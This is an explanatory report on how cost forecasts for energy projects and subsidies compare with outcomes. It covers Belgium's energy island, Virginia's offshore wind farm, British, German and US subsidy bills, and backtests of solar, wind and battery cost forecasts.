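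A year later, Ofgem's *Decision on the ASTI ODI Penalty Exemption Period request* (2025) still put the allowance at about £2 billion, although supply problems had by then led the owners to seek relief from late-delivery penalties.

Ofgem (2025) assessed the change of scope separately from the funding for three later projects: Eastern Green Links 3 and 4 and a line from Grimsby to Walpole. Energymagz reports that the projects' designs, forecast costs and dates changed, partly to reduce local environmental damage, and that the system operator expects the new designs to benefit consumers by £3–6 billion more than the old ones. Separate decisions help a later auditor tell whether a forecast cost changed because the design changed or because the original estimate was bad, provided Ofgem publishes the cost of both designs.

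### Belgium's energy island

Belgium's grid operator, Elia, is building Princess Elisabeth Island, an artificial island in the North Sea that will collect power from new wind farms. The first estimate, in 2021, was €2.2 billion. According to Brussels Signal (2024), this covered the island, its cables and the connection on land, and a later estimate was €3.6 billion. By early 2025 the figure was about €7.5 billion. Belga News Agency's *Belgium’s electricity grid operator recommends delaying costly part of energy island project* reports that the budget had doubled, which is accurate relative to the second estimate (a 108% increase). Others report that it had more than tripled, which is accurate relative to the first (a 241% increase).

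Half of the €7.5 billion was for direct-current equipment that would have connected the third of three wind farms and formed part of a new link to Britain. Elia's tender for this equipment drew bids far above the original estimates. Offshore Engineer's *Belgian Energy Island Faces Three-Year Delay as Elia Postpones HVDC Contracts* reports Elia's explanation that other European grid operators were getting similar terms.

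The Belgian energy regulator, CREG, attributed at least €1.57 billion of the increase to technical choices that Elia had made on its own, rather than to the market, according to The Brussels Times. The consultancy KPMG reviewed the costs for Elia, and Elia's *KPMG’s cost analysis of the energy island confirms unprecedented market prices* (2025) reports that some design changes contributed but market prices were the main cause. CREG's figure is about 30% of the €5.3 billion increase, which leaves most of it to other causes, so the two accounts are closer than they seem. They disagree mainly about whether Elia's choices were necessary.

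Elia first postponed the direct-current contract and later cancelled it, so it never spent that €3.75 billion. Work continues under the alternating-current contracts, which will connect 2,100 MW of the planned 3,500 MW of wind power. If the other half of the estimate is accurate, Belgium will pay about €3.75 billion for this part, 70% more than it once expected to pay for the whole hub. Offshore Energy reports that the government still wants a second link to Britain. Some of the cancelled work will therefore probably return in a different form and at a different price.

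*Princess Elisabeth Island* (2026), a summary by the European Investment Bank, gives a total cost of about €2.3 billion for the second phase of the project. Because this figure covers only that phase, its closeness to the original €2.2 billion does not show that the budget has held.

### Coastal Virginia Offshore Wind

Dominion Energy, a regulated electricity company, is building 176 turbines with a capacity of 2.6 GW off Virginia Beach. The cost totals below are nominal and exclude financing. They come from S&P Global (2021), S&P Global (2025), Virginia Business, ESG Dive and Dominion Energy (2026).

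| Date | Estimate | Completion | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021, later approved | $9.8 billion | End of 2026 | – |
| February 2025 | $10.7 billion | – | Grid upgrades |
| August 2025 | $10.9 billion | – | Tariffs |
| October 2025 | $11.2 billion | Late 2026 | Tariffs expected through 2026, now counted in advance |
| Early 2026 | $11.5 billion | Early 2027 | Federal order to stop work, tariffs |
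| Spring 2026 | $11.4 billion | Early 2027 | Supreme Court ruling against some tariffs |
| July 2026 | $11.7 billion | End of 2027 | Slower installation, new tariffs |

Dominion's latest cost increase was $288 million. Its filing shows that installation and related costs rose by about $0.4 billion, of which $0.3 billion reflects bad weather and other conditions at sea, and that tariffs on metal products added about $0.2 billion. The estimate for grid upgrades and onshore connections fell by about $0.4 billion. (Dominion rounds these amounts, so they do not add up exactly.) Without this fall, the increase would have been more than twice as large, yet news reports in August 2026 listed grid upgrades as a cause of the increase, along with tariffs and the installation schedule (Martucci, 2026, *Dominion offshore wind project cost rises nearly $300M*).

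That fall reversed part of a rise in early 2025, when PJM, the regional grid operator, assigned the project much higher upgrade costs. RTO Insider's *PJM Network Upgrades Boost Cost of Dominion OSW Project 9%* attributes the project's first cost increase to these upgrades. Even after the fall, grid costs are about $0.5 billion above the approved budget. Tariffs added more than $0.8 billion, according to Kutner (2026), in *Trump tariffs added more than $800 million to Dominion Energy’s offshore wind*. Installation added about $0.4 billion, and the stop-work order and everything else added the remaining $0.2 billion.

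An estimator in 2021 could hardly have foreseen the tariffs or the stop-work order. The increases for grid upgrades and installation are more ordinary and total about 9% of the approved budget. That is close to the average overruns of 5% to 13% for wind farms in the databases, although those averages also include the effects of any political shocks on other projects.

The $11.7 billion may not be enough. *44 Turbines Up at Largest US Offshore Wind Farm* (offshoreWIND.biz, 2026) reports that Dominion had installed 44 turbines by 30 October 2026 and still expected to install the last one at the end of 2027. It had installed the first in January, so it averaged between four and five a month. To finish on schedule, it would have to install the remaining 132 at more than nine a month. Dominion says that each turbine takes two days, but this excludes loading, transit, weather and maintenance, which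 have evidently taken most of the time so far. There is also little sign that installation is speeding up. Turbines with a combined capacity of more than 450 MW, or about 31 machines, were already running at the end of July, so Dominion installed at most 13 in the following three months.

At the average pace so far, the work would continue into 2029, though crews may well get faster. Dominion added $0.3 billion to the estimate when it moved completion from early to late 2027, or roughly $30 million per month of delay. If further delay costs the same, the $0.1 billion of contingency in the estimate will cover only three or four months.

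Dominion's customers will not pay for all of this. The company agreed to consumer protections with Virginia's attorney general in 2022 (Rankin, 2022, *Virginia’s Republican AG is worried that a $9.8 billion offshore wind project*), and state regulators then made it share the cost of any overrun. In the second quarter of 2026 it recorded a charge of $246 million for costs it does not expect to recover from customers, half of which falls on its investment partner, Stonepeak.

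Dominion also publishes an expected cost per megawatt-hour, but this figure is a poor guide to the construction budget because Dominion subtracts the revenue it expects from selling renewable energy certificates. In October 2026 the figure fell from $83 to $62 because the revenue forecast had risen, although the wind farm had not become cheaper to build. The year before, a lower revenue forecast had raised the figure from $63 to $84, Utility Dive reports.

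### Why fixed prices led to cancellations

Dominion can recover most of its approved budget from customers, so it had good reason to keep building as costs rose. Many other developers had agreed to sell their electricity at a fixed price, often years before they ordered turbines or borrowed money, so their income would not rise to cover higher interest rates and turbine prices.

Suppose a wind farm costs $3 billion to build, produces 4 million megawatt-hours a year and costs $20 per megawatt-hour to run. Repaying the $3 billion over 20 years at 5% interest takes $241 million a year, or about $60 per megawatt-hour, so the developer can bid $80. Then the construction cost rises by 20% and the interest rate rises to 7%. Repayments increase to $340 million a year, and the developer needs $105 per megawatt-hour. The higher interest rate adds almost as much to repayments as the higher construction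 cost. At the contracted $80, the wind farm would lose about $100 million a year, or roughly $1 billion in present value, so cancelling would be cheaper if the penalty were less than that.

Commonwealth Wind, a project of about 1,200 MW off Massachusetts, failed in this way. Its developer, Avangrid, won the right to negotiate contracts in December 2021. In late 2022 it told state regulators that it could no longer finance the project at the agreed price, citing interest rates, commodity prices and supply shortages. In July 2023 it agreed to pay three utilities $48 million, less than a twentieth of the loss in the example above, to end the contracts.

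Avangrid never reached a final investment decision on Commonwealth Wind, so the project cannot appear in a database that measures overruns from that point. The same rise in costs that led to a 19% increase in Virginia therefore produced no measured overrun in Massachusetts. A low average overrun for wind farms is thus weak evidence that a government's planned wind farms will be built at the price it expects.

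### Why the databases and the programmes disagree

The choice of baseline explains much of the gap between the small overruns on completed power lines and the steep rise in grid programmes. The databases mostly start from an approved construction budget, whereas a programme total starts from a plan, often before anyone has asked a supplier for a price. If Elia had signed its direct-current contract for €3.75 billion and finished on budget, a database starting from the investment decision would record no overrun, because all of the increase came before that decision.

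The period also matters, because most of the owners in the databases bought their equipment before the recent shortages, and Ofgem's obsolete benchmarks are direct evidence that older prices no longer apply. The kinds of project also differ. A conventional overhead line uses familiar parts from many suppliers, while an undersea direct-current link depends on a few cable and converter manufacturers, all with full order books.

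Added scope accounts for the doubling of the British total, but the German total rose even though the operators cut the scope. For an unchanged German network, the real increase was 23% to 30%. This is the closest available equivalent to the cost overruns recorded in databases, and it is far above the average overruns for transmission lines, which range from −3.6% to 8%.

Projects completed over the next decade will show whether those averages still hold. About €176 billion of the German plan, nearly half, is for projects already under construction or going through permitting. Overruns on transmission lines will grow as these projects finish if their owners committed the money before prices rose. If they committed it afterwards, the averages may stay low even though the grid costs much more than planned. For now, the database averages are a reasonable guide for a line whose suppliers have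 already quoted firm prices, but a plan for lines that won't be ordered until the 2030s needs a much wider cost range.

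## How official forecasts of subsidies and tax credits compare with the bills

A developer with a guaranteed price does not have to worry about the power market, but whoever pays the guarantee does. Governments have supported most wind and solar power with such guarantees or with tax credits. Many of these schemes are open-ended, meaning that every project that meets the rules gets the money, so the budget is only a forecast. The annual cost is simple to write down:

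Support cost = quantity supported × support per unit

The bill for a subsidy is the rate paid per unit multiplied by the quantity, which may be megawatt-hours of wind power or the number of electric cars sold. A ministry can choose the rate it offers, but thousands of households and companies decide how much to build or buy. Because errors in the rate and the quantity multiply, the bill is 69% over forecast if both are 30% over.

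### What a contract for difference costs

In many schemes, the support per unit also depends on the market price of electricity. A British contract for difference guarantees a generator a fixed price for each megawatt-hour. Consumers pay the difference through a levy on their bills when the market price is lower, and the generator pays back the excess when it is higher. If the guaranteed price is £80 and the contracts cover 20 million MWh a year, each £1 that the market price falls below £80 adds £20 million to the annual levy.

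| Market price per MWh | Market value of the electricity | Support | Total cost of this electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | £1.0 billion | £600 million paid to generators | £1.6 billion |
| £60 | £1.2 billion | £400 million paid to generators | £1.6 billion |
| £100 | £2.0 billion | £400 million returned by generators | £1.6 billion |

The subsidy differs by £1 billion between the first and last rows, although the wind farms and their output are the same. Consumers pay £1.6 billion for this electricity in every case. When the market price is £50, the subsidy is highest, but consumers' total bills are lowest because their other electricity is cheapest.

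Support is the difference between a guaranteed price and the market price of power. Because this difference is smaller than either price, it is very sensitive to the market price. If the guaranteed price is £80 and a ministry expects a market price of £60, it forecasts a subsidy of £20. If the market price turns out to be £50, it is 17% below forecast, but the subsidy is £30, which is 50% above forecast.

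Hinkley Point C has a 35-year contract of this kind, which fixes its price in real terms. When the government agreed the price in 2013, it expected to make top-up payments of about £6 billion over the contract. By 2016 the estimate was about £30 billion, mainly because forecasts of power prices had fallen.

### Britain's Levy Control Framework

In 2011 the Treasury and the energy department created the Levy Control Framework to limit what energy schemes could add to bills. From late 2012, its cap covered contracts for difference and two older schemes that accepted every eligible project, the Renewables Obligation and Feed-in Tariffs. The cap for 2020–21 was £7.6 billion, and the Treasury could penalise the department if forecast costs exceeded it by more than 20%. The forecasts below come from the National Audit Office's *Controlling the consumer-funded costs of energy policies* (2016) and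 are in 2011–12 prices.

| Date of forecast | Expected cost in 2020–21 | Against the cap |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | £6.9 billion | −9% |
| February 2015 | £7.1 billion | −7% |
| June 2015 | £9.1 billion | +20% |
| July 2016 | £8.7 billion | +14% |

All four figures predate the year they describe, so they show how much the forecast changed rather than its final error. Little of the £2.0 billion increase in four months was due to bad luck. The slump in fossil fuel prices, which few experts had expected, accounts for £0.3 billion. Higher expected output from offshore turbines added £0.6 billion, and higher expected uptake of Feed-in Tariffs added £0.5 billion. Everything else accounts for the remaining £0.6 billion or so.

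The department could have spotted much of this earlier. It had not updated its assumption about new offshore turbines for 18 months, and its main exercises to collect data on technology costs were two years apart. In February 2015 it auctioned contracts worth £615 million in top-up payments, and a month later it discovered that it was on course to exceed the cap. The oversight board did not meet between November 2013 and July 2015.

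Officials had made a similar mistake before. In 2011, successful solar applications for Feed-in Tariffs were more than double the number the department had modelled. An internal review recommended better market intelligence, but the department did not circulate the findings widely or check whether anyone had acted on them.

The Energy Institute's *Levy Control Framework ‘needs to give more value for money’* reports that a parliamentary committee later worried about a "culture of optimism bias" in the department. That phrase only partly fits these forecasts, because officials' optimism about the bill came from pessimism about the technology. They expected fewer solar panels and less electricity from each turbine than were delivered.

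The department responded by closing the Renewables Obligation to new wind and solar projects a year early and capping the capacity that Feed-in Tariffs would support. Such limits make the bill more predictable, but they can stop projects that the government would otherwise want.

The cap measured the wrong thing in some respects. Between November 2014 and July 2016, officials lowered their projections of wholesale energy prices. The National Audit Office calculates that this added £5 to a typical household's expected 2020 bill through the Framework but took £187 off the rest. Only the £5 counted towards the cap. A minister trying to stay under the cap would therefore have a reason to cut support for renewables when power was cheap and expand it when power was expensive, even though the contracts last 15 years or more.

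### Germany's surcharge and federal payments

Since 2000, Germany's Renewable Energy Act (EEG) has guaranteed prices to wind and solar operators for 20 years at a time. For most of the period since 2000, electricity customers paid the difference between the guaranteed prices and market revenue through a surcharge on their bills.

In 2004 the environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, said this support would cost a household about €1 a month, the price of a scoop of ice cream. That was roughly true at the time, when the surcharge was about half a cent per kilowatt-hour, or €1.50 a month for a household using 3,500 kWh a year. By 2011 the surcharge was 3.5 cents, and Chancellor Angela Merkel told parliament it should not rise further. It reached 5.3 cents in 2013 and peaked at 6.9 cents in 2017, or about €20 a month before tax for the same household.

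Trittin's figure was a poor guide to later costs because the payments accumulate. If a country signs the same amount of 20-year contracts on the same terms every year, the annual bill in year ten is ten times the bill in year one. Germany also installed over 7 GW of solar capacity in each of 2010, 2011 and 2012, against a target of 2.5 to 3.5 GW a year, as panel prices fell faster than the government cut the guaranteed rates. Falling wholesale prices widened the gap the surcharge had to cover, and exemptions for heavy industry left other customers with a larger share of the cost.

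The government used tax revenue to hold the surcharge at 6.5 cents in 2021 and abolished it in July 2022, so the federal budget now pays. The recent figures below come from the Bundestag; pv magazine's *German government funding for renewable energy expected tor each €18 billion* (2024); Bayern Innovativ's *Federal government subsidizes renewables with 15 billion euros* (2025); the grid operators' *EEG financing requirements 2026* (2025); Clean Energy Wire's *High electricity prices to cut Germany’s renewables support by €4.2 bln* (2026); and Janzing (2026), in *Förderung der Energiewende*.

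| Year | Budget or forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | €10.6 billion budgeted | About €19.4 billion, including €8.8 billion the government sought to add |
| 2025 | Over €18 billion forecast | €15.0 billion paid by the end of October |
| 2026 | €16.2 billion forecast | About €12–13.5 billion expected |
| 2027 | About €16.5 billion in the draft budget | €17.5 billion forecast |

The 2024 budget was little more than half of what the government turned out to need. pv magazine reports that one reason was the large number of hours with negative market prices. Solar plants all produce most at midday, so they push the price down just when they have the most to sell. A forecast can therefore get the average power price right and still overestimate what solar plants will earn.

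The German Renewable Energy Federation (BEE), an industry group, argued that the grid operators made this kind of error in the official forecast for 2026 by assuming much too high a market value for wind and solar power, which would make their subsidy forecast too low (BEE, 2025). BEE may have been right about market values, but the 2026 subsidy looks likely to be smaller than forecast because gas made electricity in general more expensive, which had a larger effect.

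BEE put the 2026 saving at €4.2 billion, but press reports disagree on what it is measured against. Clean Energy Wire describes it as a saving against the plan, which implies a bill of about €12 billion. *4,2 Milliarden Euro weniger Haushaltsbelastung durch EEG-Anlagen als 2025* (2026) measures it against the previous year, which implies a bill of about €13.5 billion.

Most of the money still goes to old contracts. The consultancy enervis, in an analysis commissioned by a renewable energy association, estimates average support at 6.58 cents per kWh for older wind and solar plants and 0.72 cents for those that have won auctions since the start of 2025 (Clean Energy Wire, *New wind and solar cost Germany fraction of current support*, 2026). Ending support for new plants would therefore save little at first. But support covers the gap between a plant's guaranteed price and its market revenue,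 and for new plants that gap is small. If market revenue fell by one cent per kWh, support for new plants would more than double, while support for old ones would rise by about 15%.

German operators have so far been able to keep the extra revenue when market prices exceed the guaranteed price. In the earlier example, a government with such a scheme would pay £600 million when power costs £50 but get nothing back when it costs £100. Clean Energy Wire's *Q&A* (2026) explains that, from 2027, EU rules require state-supported operators to return windfall profits. Germany's governing parties were still negotiating the necessary reform in early December 2026. Government sources said that one compromise, since withdrawn, would have cost €20 billion more than the economy ministry's first draft, including €14 billion for bioenergy.

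### The US Inflation Reduction Act

Most American support comes as tax credits, whose cost depends more on how many people claim them than on the power price. The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 created or extended credits for clean electricity, electric vehicles, factories and hydrogen. Congress relied on two official bodies to estimate its cost. The staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation estimate the effects of tax laws, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) combines those estimates with its own figures for spending.

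The committee first estimated that the energy credits would cost $270 billion over ten years. CRFB's *CBO Scores IRA with $238 Billion of Deficit Reduction* gives $391 billion for all the energy and climate provisions, including grants and other spending. The later figures below come from the Tax Foundation, the Penn Wharton Budget Model (PWBM, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania), Reuters' *US clean energy tax subsidies to cost $825 billion over 10 years* (2025), and the Cato Institute (a libertarian think tank).

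| Date | Estimator | Coverage | Fiscal years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Joint Committee on Taxation | Energy tax credits | 2022–2031 | $270 billion |
| April 2023 | Joint Committee on Taxation | Credits, without electric vehicles | – | $570 billion |
| April 2023 | PWBM | All climate and energy provisions | 2023–2032 | $1,045 billion |
| Mid-2023 | Joint Committee on Taxation | Energy tax credits | 2023–2033 | $663 billion |
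| January 2025 | CBO | Energy tax credits | 2025–2035 | $825 billion |
| 2025 | Cato Institute | Energy subsidies | Ten years | $936 billion–$1.97 trillion |

PWBM's *Inflation Reduction Act* (2022) found almost the same effect on the federal budget as CBO's first estimate and attributed the small difference to a corporate tax, which implies that the two had similar energy figures. Eight months later, after asking private-sector experts how quickly companies would use the provisions, PWBM put the energy and climate part at 2.7 times CBO's original figure. When two models share assumptions about uptake, their agreement is weak evidence that those assumptions are right.

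The rise from $270 billion to $825 billion overstates the forecasting error because the two figures cover different years. The $270 billion figure starts in fiscal 2022, which ended only six weeks after the act became law. The $825 billion figure covers 2025 to 2035, so it leaves out the slow early years. Reuters calls this period ten years, but it is eleven if both end years count.

A simple example shows how much the change of period can matter. If the credits cost nothing in 2022 and $6 billion more each year after that, the total for 2022–2031 is $270 billion, the same as the official score. The total for 2025–2035 is then $468 billion if the annual cost stays level after 2031, or $528 billion if it keeps growing. On these assumptions, the change of period explains between a third and a half of the $555 billion increase, leaving about $300–360 billion for higher uptake, new rules and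 other causes. The true effect may be smaller, since some credits were due to expire at the end of 2032.

The difference in time periods explains much less of the gap between CBO's first figure and PWBM's later one. Moving the ten-year period forward by one year, as PWBM did, adds about a fifth to the estimate if the assumptions stay the same.

The Hill's *Greater-than-expected investment in EVs, wind, solar swells cost of Inflation Reduction Act* reports that CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, attributed part of the extra cost to more people claiming credits for electric vehicles. Some of that uptake resulted from decisions made after the first estimate. The Treasury let leased cars qualify under looser conditions than purchased ones, and new limits on exhaust emissions encouraged carmakers to sell more electric vehicles, many of which would qualify for a credit. Forecasters in 2022 could hardly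 have known the details of either rule. Still, a law that leaves important definitions to a government department has an uncertain cost from the start, and a single figure does not show that uncertainty.

In 2025 Congress ended many of the credits early. The consumer electric-vehicle credits now end on 30 September 2025 instead of 31 December 2032, according to a summary from Senator Shaheen's office. The Tax Foundation estimated that the House's version of the cuts would raise $468 billion over ten years, down from $487 billion for an earlier draft. It attributed most of that change to a new baseline. The Senate amended the bill before it became law, so the $468 billion estimate does not apply to the final version.

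Even so, the expected saving from partly repealing the credits was 73% larger than the original estimate of their entire cost. This was possible because the saving was measured against a forecast of what the credits would cost if Congress did nothing, and that forecast had risen so much. Estimates for some individual credits were especially uncertain. For example, the Tax Foundation had estimated that repealing the hydrogen credit would save over $75 billion, well above several other estimates.

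Nobody can now measure what the 2022 law would have cost over its first ten years, because tax records through 2031 will mostly cover claims made under different rules. Even the early records are an imperfect test of the forecasts, since some buyers and developers will have hurried to qualify before the new deadlines.

### Transfers, costs to society and successful deployment

When Germany replaced its surcharge with federal money, electricity customers paid less and taxpayers paid more, but the wind farms and solar panels cost the same. Economists call such a payment a transfer because it moves money between people without using up labour, steel, land or fuel. A project's cost to society is the value of the resources it uses up, plus any harm it causes, such as pollution.

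Britain has made similar changes within its energy bills. In 2015 it exempted energy-intensive industry from part of the cost of the Framework's schemes. The government expected this to add about £5 to the average household bill without changing the schemes' total cost. Overpaying a developer is also mainly a transfer. The National Audit Office cites an estimate by Britain's competition regulator that offshore wind contracts awarded without an auction cost consumers an extra £250–310 million a year. Most of that would be higher profit for the owners, but consumers could have had the same wind farms for less.

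In the contract example, the subsidy was £600 million when the market price was £50. Suppose the guaranteed £80 per MWh just covers the full cost of the wind power, and the gas power it replaces costs £50 per MWh to generate and does £40 of climate damage that nobody pays for. Society then spends £80 to avoid £90 of costs, so it gains £10 per MWh, or £200 million a year. If the climate damage is only £10, society loses £400 million a year. The subsidy is £600 million in both cases, so its size cannot show whether the policy is worthwhile. A full calculation would also include the costs of grids and backup capacity, and the economic harm from the taxes or levies that fund the subsidy.

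Wind and solar farms also lower the wholesale price by displacing plants that are more expensive to run. Consumers gain from this, but much of what they gain is lost by other generators. Estimates of the British saving in 2014 range from £0.4 billion, if companies would otherwise have built new gas plants, to £1.5 billion, if they would have built nothing. The framework's cap did not account for this saving or for the cost of balancing variable wind and solar output.

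A subsidy overspend also differs from a construction overrun because the extra money can buy additional output. If a subsidy costs double because twice as many wind farms qualify, the country gets twice as much wind power at the same support per unit. A reactor that costs double its budget still produces only the electricity its owner planned.

Extra renewable electricity probably explains some of Britain's overspend, but not all of it. The government had wanted renewables to supply at least 30% of electricity in 2020, and by 2016 it expected 35%. Its forecast of renewable generation in 2020 rose by 13% between 2013 and 2015, from 109 to 123 terawatt-hours, while forecast support costs rose by 26% between 2013 and 2016.

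Higher uptake is a success only if the subsidy caused it. A driver who would have leased an electric car anyway raises the cost of an American tax credit without adding to the number of electric cars. Tax records show how many people claimed the credits but not how many would have chosen differently without them, so the rise in claims alone cannot show how well the credits worked.

The bill also depends on when capacity is bought. Germany bought much of its solar capacity when panels were expensive and is still paying for it. Each panel would have cost less later, but Clean Energy Wire notes that German support is credited with lowering the price of renewable technology in other countries. If Germany and other early buyers had all waited, panel prices might have fallen more slowly.

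## How past forecasts of technology costs turned out

British and German officials misjudged their subsidy bills partly because they did not expect wind and solar power to grow so quickly or solar panels to become so cheap. Most energy modellers and many experts made the same mistake. Their forecasts are easier to check than a ministry's, because manufacturers sell millions of panels and battery packs every year and analysts track the prices.

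### Testing a forecast against the past

In a backtest, a researcher picks a past year, say 2000, uses only data up to that year to forecast later costs, and compares the forecasts with the actual costs. Repeating this for many starting years and technologies shows how large the forecasting method's errors usually are.

The forecast range matters as much as the central figure. A method's 90% ranges should contain the actual cost in about nine cases out of ten. But a very wide range will nearly always contain the actual cost, so a good method also needs a central forecast close to that cost.

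Backtests make a forecasting method look more accurate than real forecasting does, because the researcher already knows how history turned out and may unintentionally choose a method that fits it. Forecasts published at the time avoid this problem, but there are far fewer of them.

### Wright's law and learning rates

Many cost forecasts use a rule that the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright published in 1936, after studying the cost of building aeroplanes:

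C = C0 × (Q/Q0)^(−b)

C0 is today's unit cost, and Q0 is cumulative output, the total number of units made so far. C is the unit cost when cumulative output reaches Q, and b measures how strongly cost falls as cumulative output grows. Each doubling of cumulative output multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate, the percentage fall per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b).

| Learning rate | b | Fall in cost after cumulative output doubles | Fall after it rises tenfold |
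|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.152 | 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 0.322 | 20% | 52% |
| 28% | 0.474 | 28% | 66% |

A forecaster therefore needs both a learning rate and a forecast of output. Suppose a forecaster knows the true learning rate is 20% but expects output to double, and it actually rises tenfold. The forecaster will predict that costs fall by 20%, when they actually fall by 52%.

The main alternative is a general form of Moore's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year regardless of output. The two rules give almost the same forecast unless output growth speeds up or slows down. For example, lithium-ion battery production grew by 30% a year between 1995 and 2018, while costs fell by 12% a year. Extrapolating the 12% decline gives almost the same forecast as applying the equivalent learning rate of about 29% and assuming that output keeps growing by 30% a year.

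### What energy models expected of solar power

The least accurate forecasts came from integrated assessment models, an influential group of models that simulate the economy, the energy system and the climate together. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, relies on them to compare ways of cutting emissions. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of the cost of installing solar power between 2010 and 2020. The teams projected an average fall of 2.6% a year, and none projected as much as 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year.

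The average projection had solar system costs falling 2.6% a year, or 23% over ten years. They actually fell 15% a year, or 80%, so systems in 2020 cost about a quarter of what the average projection implied. The modellers call these figures projections rather than forecasts because each one depends on assumptions about policy. That is a weak defence here, since the 2,905 scenarios covered many different policies and all of them projected costs that were too high.

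Many of the models already used Wright's law, but they also limited how fast solar power could grow and set a "floor" below which its cost could not fall. Modellers add such limits because models that account for future cost declines would otherwise project impossibly fast growth in solar power. Actual costs have since fallen below several of these floors.

Simple extrapolation of past prices did much better. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used prices from 1977 to 2009 to forecast that solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. The International Renewable Energy Agency later put the average cost for new large solar farms in 2020 at 5.7 cents. The match is partly lucky, because the forecast was for household systems, which usually cost more than large farms.

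### Experts and models against 2019 costs

Analysts often ask experts instead, especially about new technologies with little price history. In an expert elicitation, a structured survey designed to limit bias, each expert gives a central estimate of a future cost and a range around it.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tests expert elicitations and four statistical models, some using Wright's law and some Moore's, against actual costs in 2019. The forecasts start from various past years and look at most ten years ahead. They cover six technologies, which CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists as nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser.

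The models' 5th-to-95th-percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. Wider ranges alone don't explain the models' better performance, because their central forecasts were also closer for five of the six technologies. In the 2030 forecasts for ten technologies, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. Given the 2019 results, the experts were probably overconfident again.

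All the methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. For five of the six, the central forecasts were above the actual 2019 cost. The models assume that costs will keep falling at their past rate, so progress must have sped up. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was structural change across the energy sector, as many governments supported clean technologies at once.

Six technologies are too few to rank the methods conclusively. Even a perfectly calibrated method would have about a 47% chance of missing at least once in six independent tests of a 90% range (1 − 0.9^6). These six tests were not independent, because the same policies and interest rates affected several of the technologies. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* warns against concluding that models beat experts in most cases.

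### The wind surveys of 2015 and 2020

Forecasts of wind power costs show in more detail how experts go wrong. In 2015 a team led by Ryan Wiser at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory surveyed 163 specialists about the future levelised cost of wind power (Wiser, Jenni and colleagues, 2016, *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs*). Levelised cost is the average cost of each unit of electricity over a plant's life, including finance. Each expert gave a median forecast, a high one, and a low one that they thought costs had only a 10% chance of falling below.

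*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021) compares experts' earlier forecasts with actual costs five years later. Between 2014 and 2019, the cost of onshore wind fell by 28% to 36% and the cost of offshore wind by 28% to 49%, depending on the data source. Both costs were below even the typical expert's low forecast.

The experts had expected larger turbines to reduce costs, but not so soon. In five years, turbines achieved 44% to 48% of the growth in capacity that the experts had forecast for the 16 years to 2030. New auctions also forced developers to compete on price. Cheap finance and steel helped too, but Wiser and colleagues estimate that allowing for them narrows the gap by only about 5% of the cost of onshore wind.

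Learning curves would have done no better. The historical learning rate for onshore wind was 10% to 20%, but between 2014 and 2019 costs fell by 35% to 46% per doubling. Offshore wind had become more expensive between 2000 and 2014, so extrapolating that trend would probably have predicted further increases, whereas the experts at least predicted a reversal. These results are hard to reconcile with Meng and colleagues' test, in which models clearly outperformed experts. Part of the explanation may be that the models in that test had wide ranges, while Wiser's comparison uses a central forecast.

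The experts whose 2015 forecasts proved more accurate had given lower median and low forecasts, with a bigger gap between the two. Accuracy did not differ measurably between experts from companies, universities and governments. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who worries that industry insiders will exaggerate their technology's prospects, although it covers only one technology over five good years.

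In 2020 the team surveyed 140 experts, who expected costs to fall by 37% to 49% by 2050. These percentages were similar to those in the first survey, but they started from a much lower cost, so the 2050 forecasts were 43% to 54% lower in dollars than the first survey's. The new onshore forecasts imply a learning rate of about 13%, back within the historical range.

The experts in both surveys were told to ignore changes in interest rates and material prices. Excluding these makes sense in a study of technology, but these costs rose after 2021 and led developers such as Avangrid to cancel their contracts. A ministry that budgeted for wind farms using the 2020 forecasts would have left out the main risk of the next few years.

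### How Way and colleagues forecast costs

Way and colleagues wanted forecasts with ranges that had a track record. Their method adds random shocks to Wright's law:

change in log cost = −b × change in log cumulative output + this year's shock + 0.19 × last year's shock

The forecast range is wider when past shocks were larger. It is also wider when the price history is short, because the estimate of b is less certain. The method can forecast a rise in cost, and it gives a rise a higher probability for technologies with erratic prices. It uses 0.19 for every technology because fitting a separate value to each short price history would make forecasts worse.

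The method's backtest comes from *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), which tested a version of Moore's law on 53 technologies, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017). Across about 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, made up to 20 years ahead, the actual errors were about as large as the method had predicted. This is much stronger evidence than most cost forecasts have, but the forecasts overlap and draw on only 50 price histories, so they contain far less information than 6,000 independent forecasts would.

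When Way and colleagues applied the method to past data on solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell inside its 95% ranges. Their forecast for solar electricity in 2050, if the world replaces fossil fuels quickly, ranges from about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour. So even a well-tested method leaves a twentyfold range over 30 years, which a single forecast line would not show.

They then added up the cost of the whole energy system under different scenarios. They estimated that, compared with continued reliance on fossil fuels, a fast transition would save about $12 trillion in present value at a discount rate of 1.4%, or about $5 trillion at 5%, before counting any climate damage. They gave the fast transition about an 80% chance of being cheaper. That probability depends on the model's assumptions as well as on the cost forecasts, and no one has backtested the model of the whole system.

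### Three objections to the method

One objection is that the 50 technologies are mostly successes, because researchers need a long series of prices and output, and products that fail early don't leave one. Even milk, one of the slow improvers in the data, fell in cost by about 2% a year over 78 years. Way and colleagues accept that most technologies do not get steadily cheaper, and mention fossil fuels, carbon capture and nuclear power, whose costs have risen in many countries. They reply that rates of improvement persist, so a forecaster can identify the improving technologies from their past prices.

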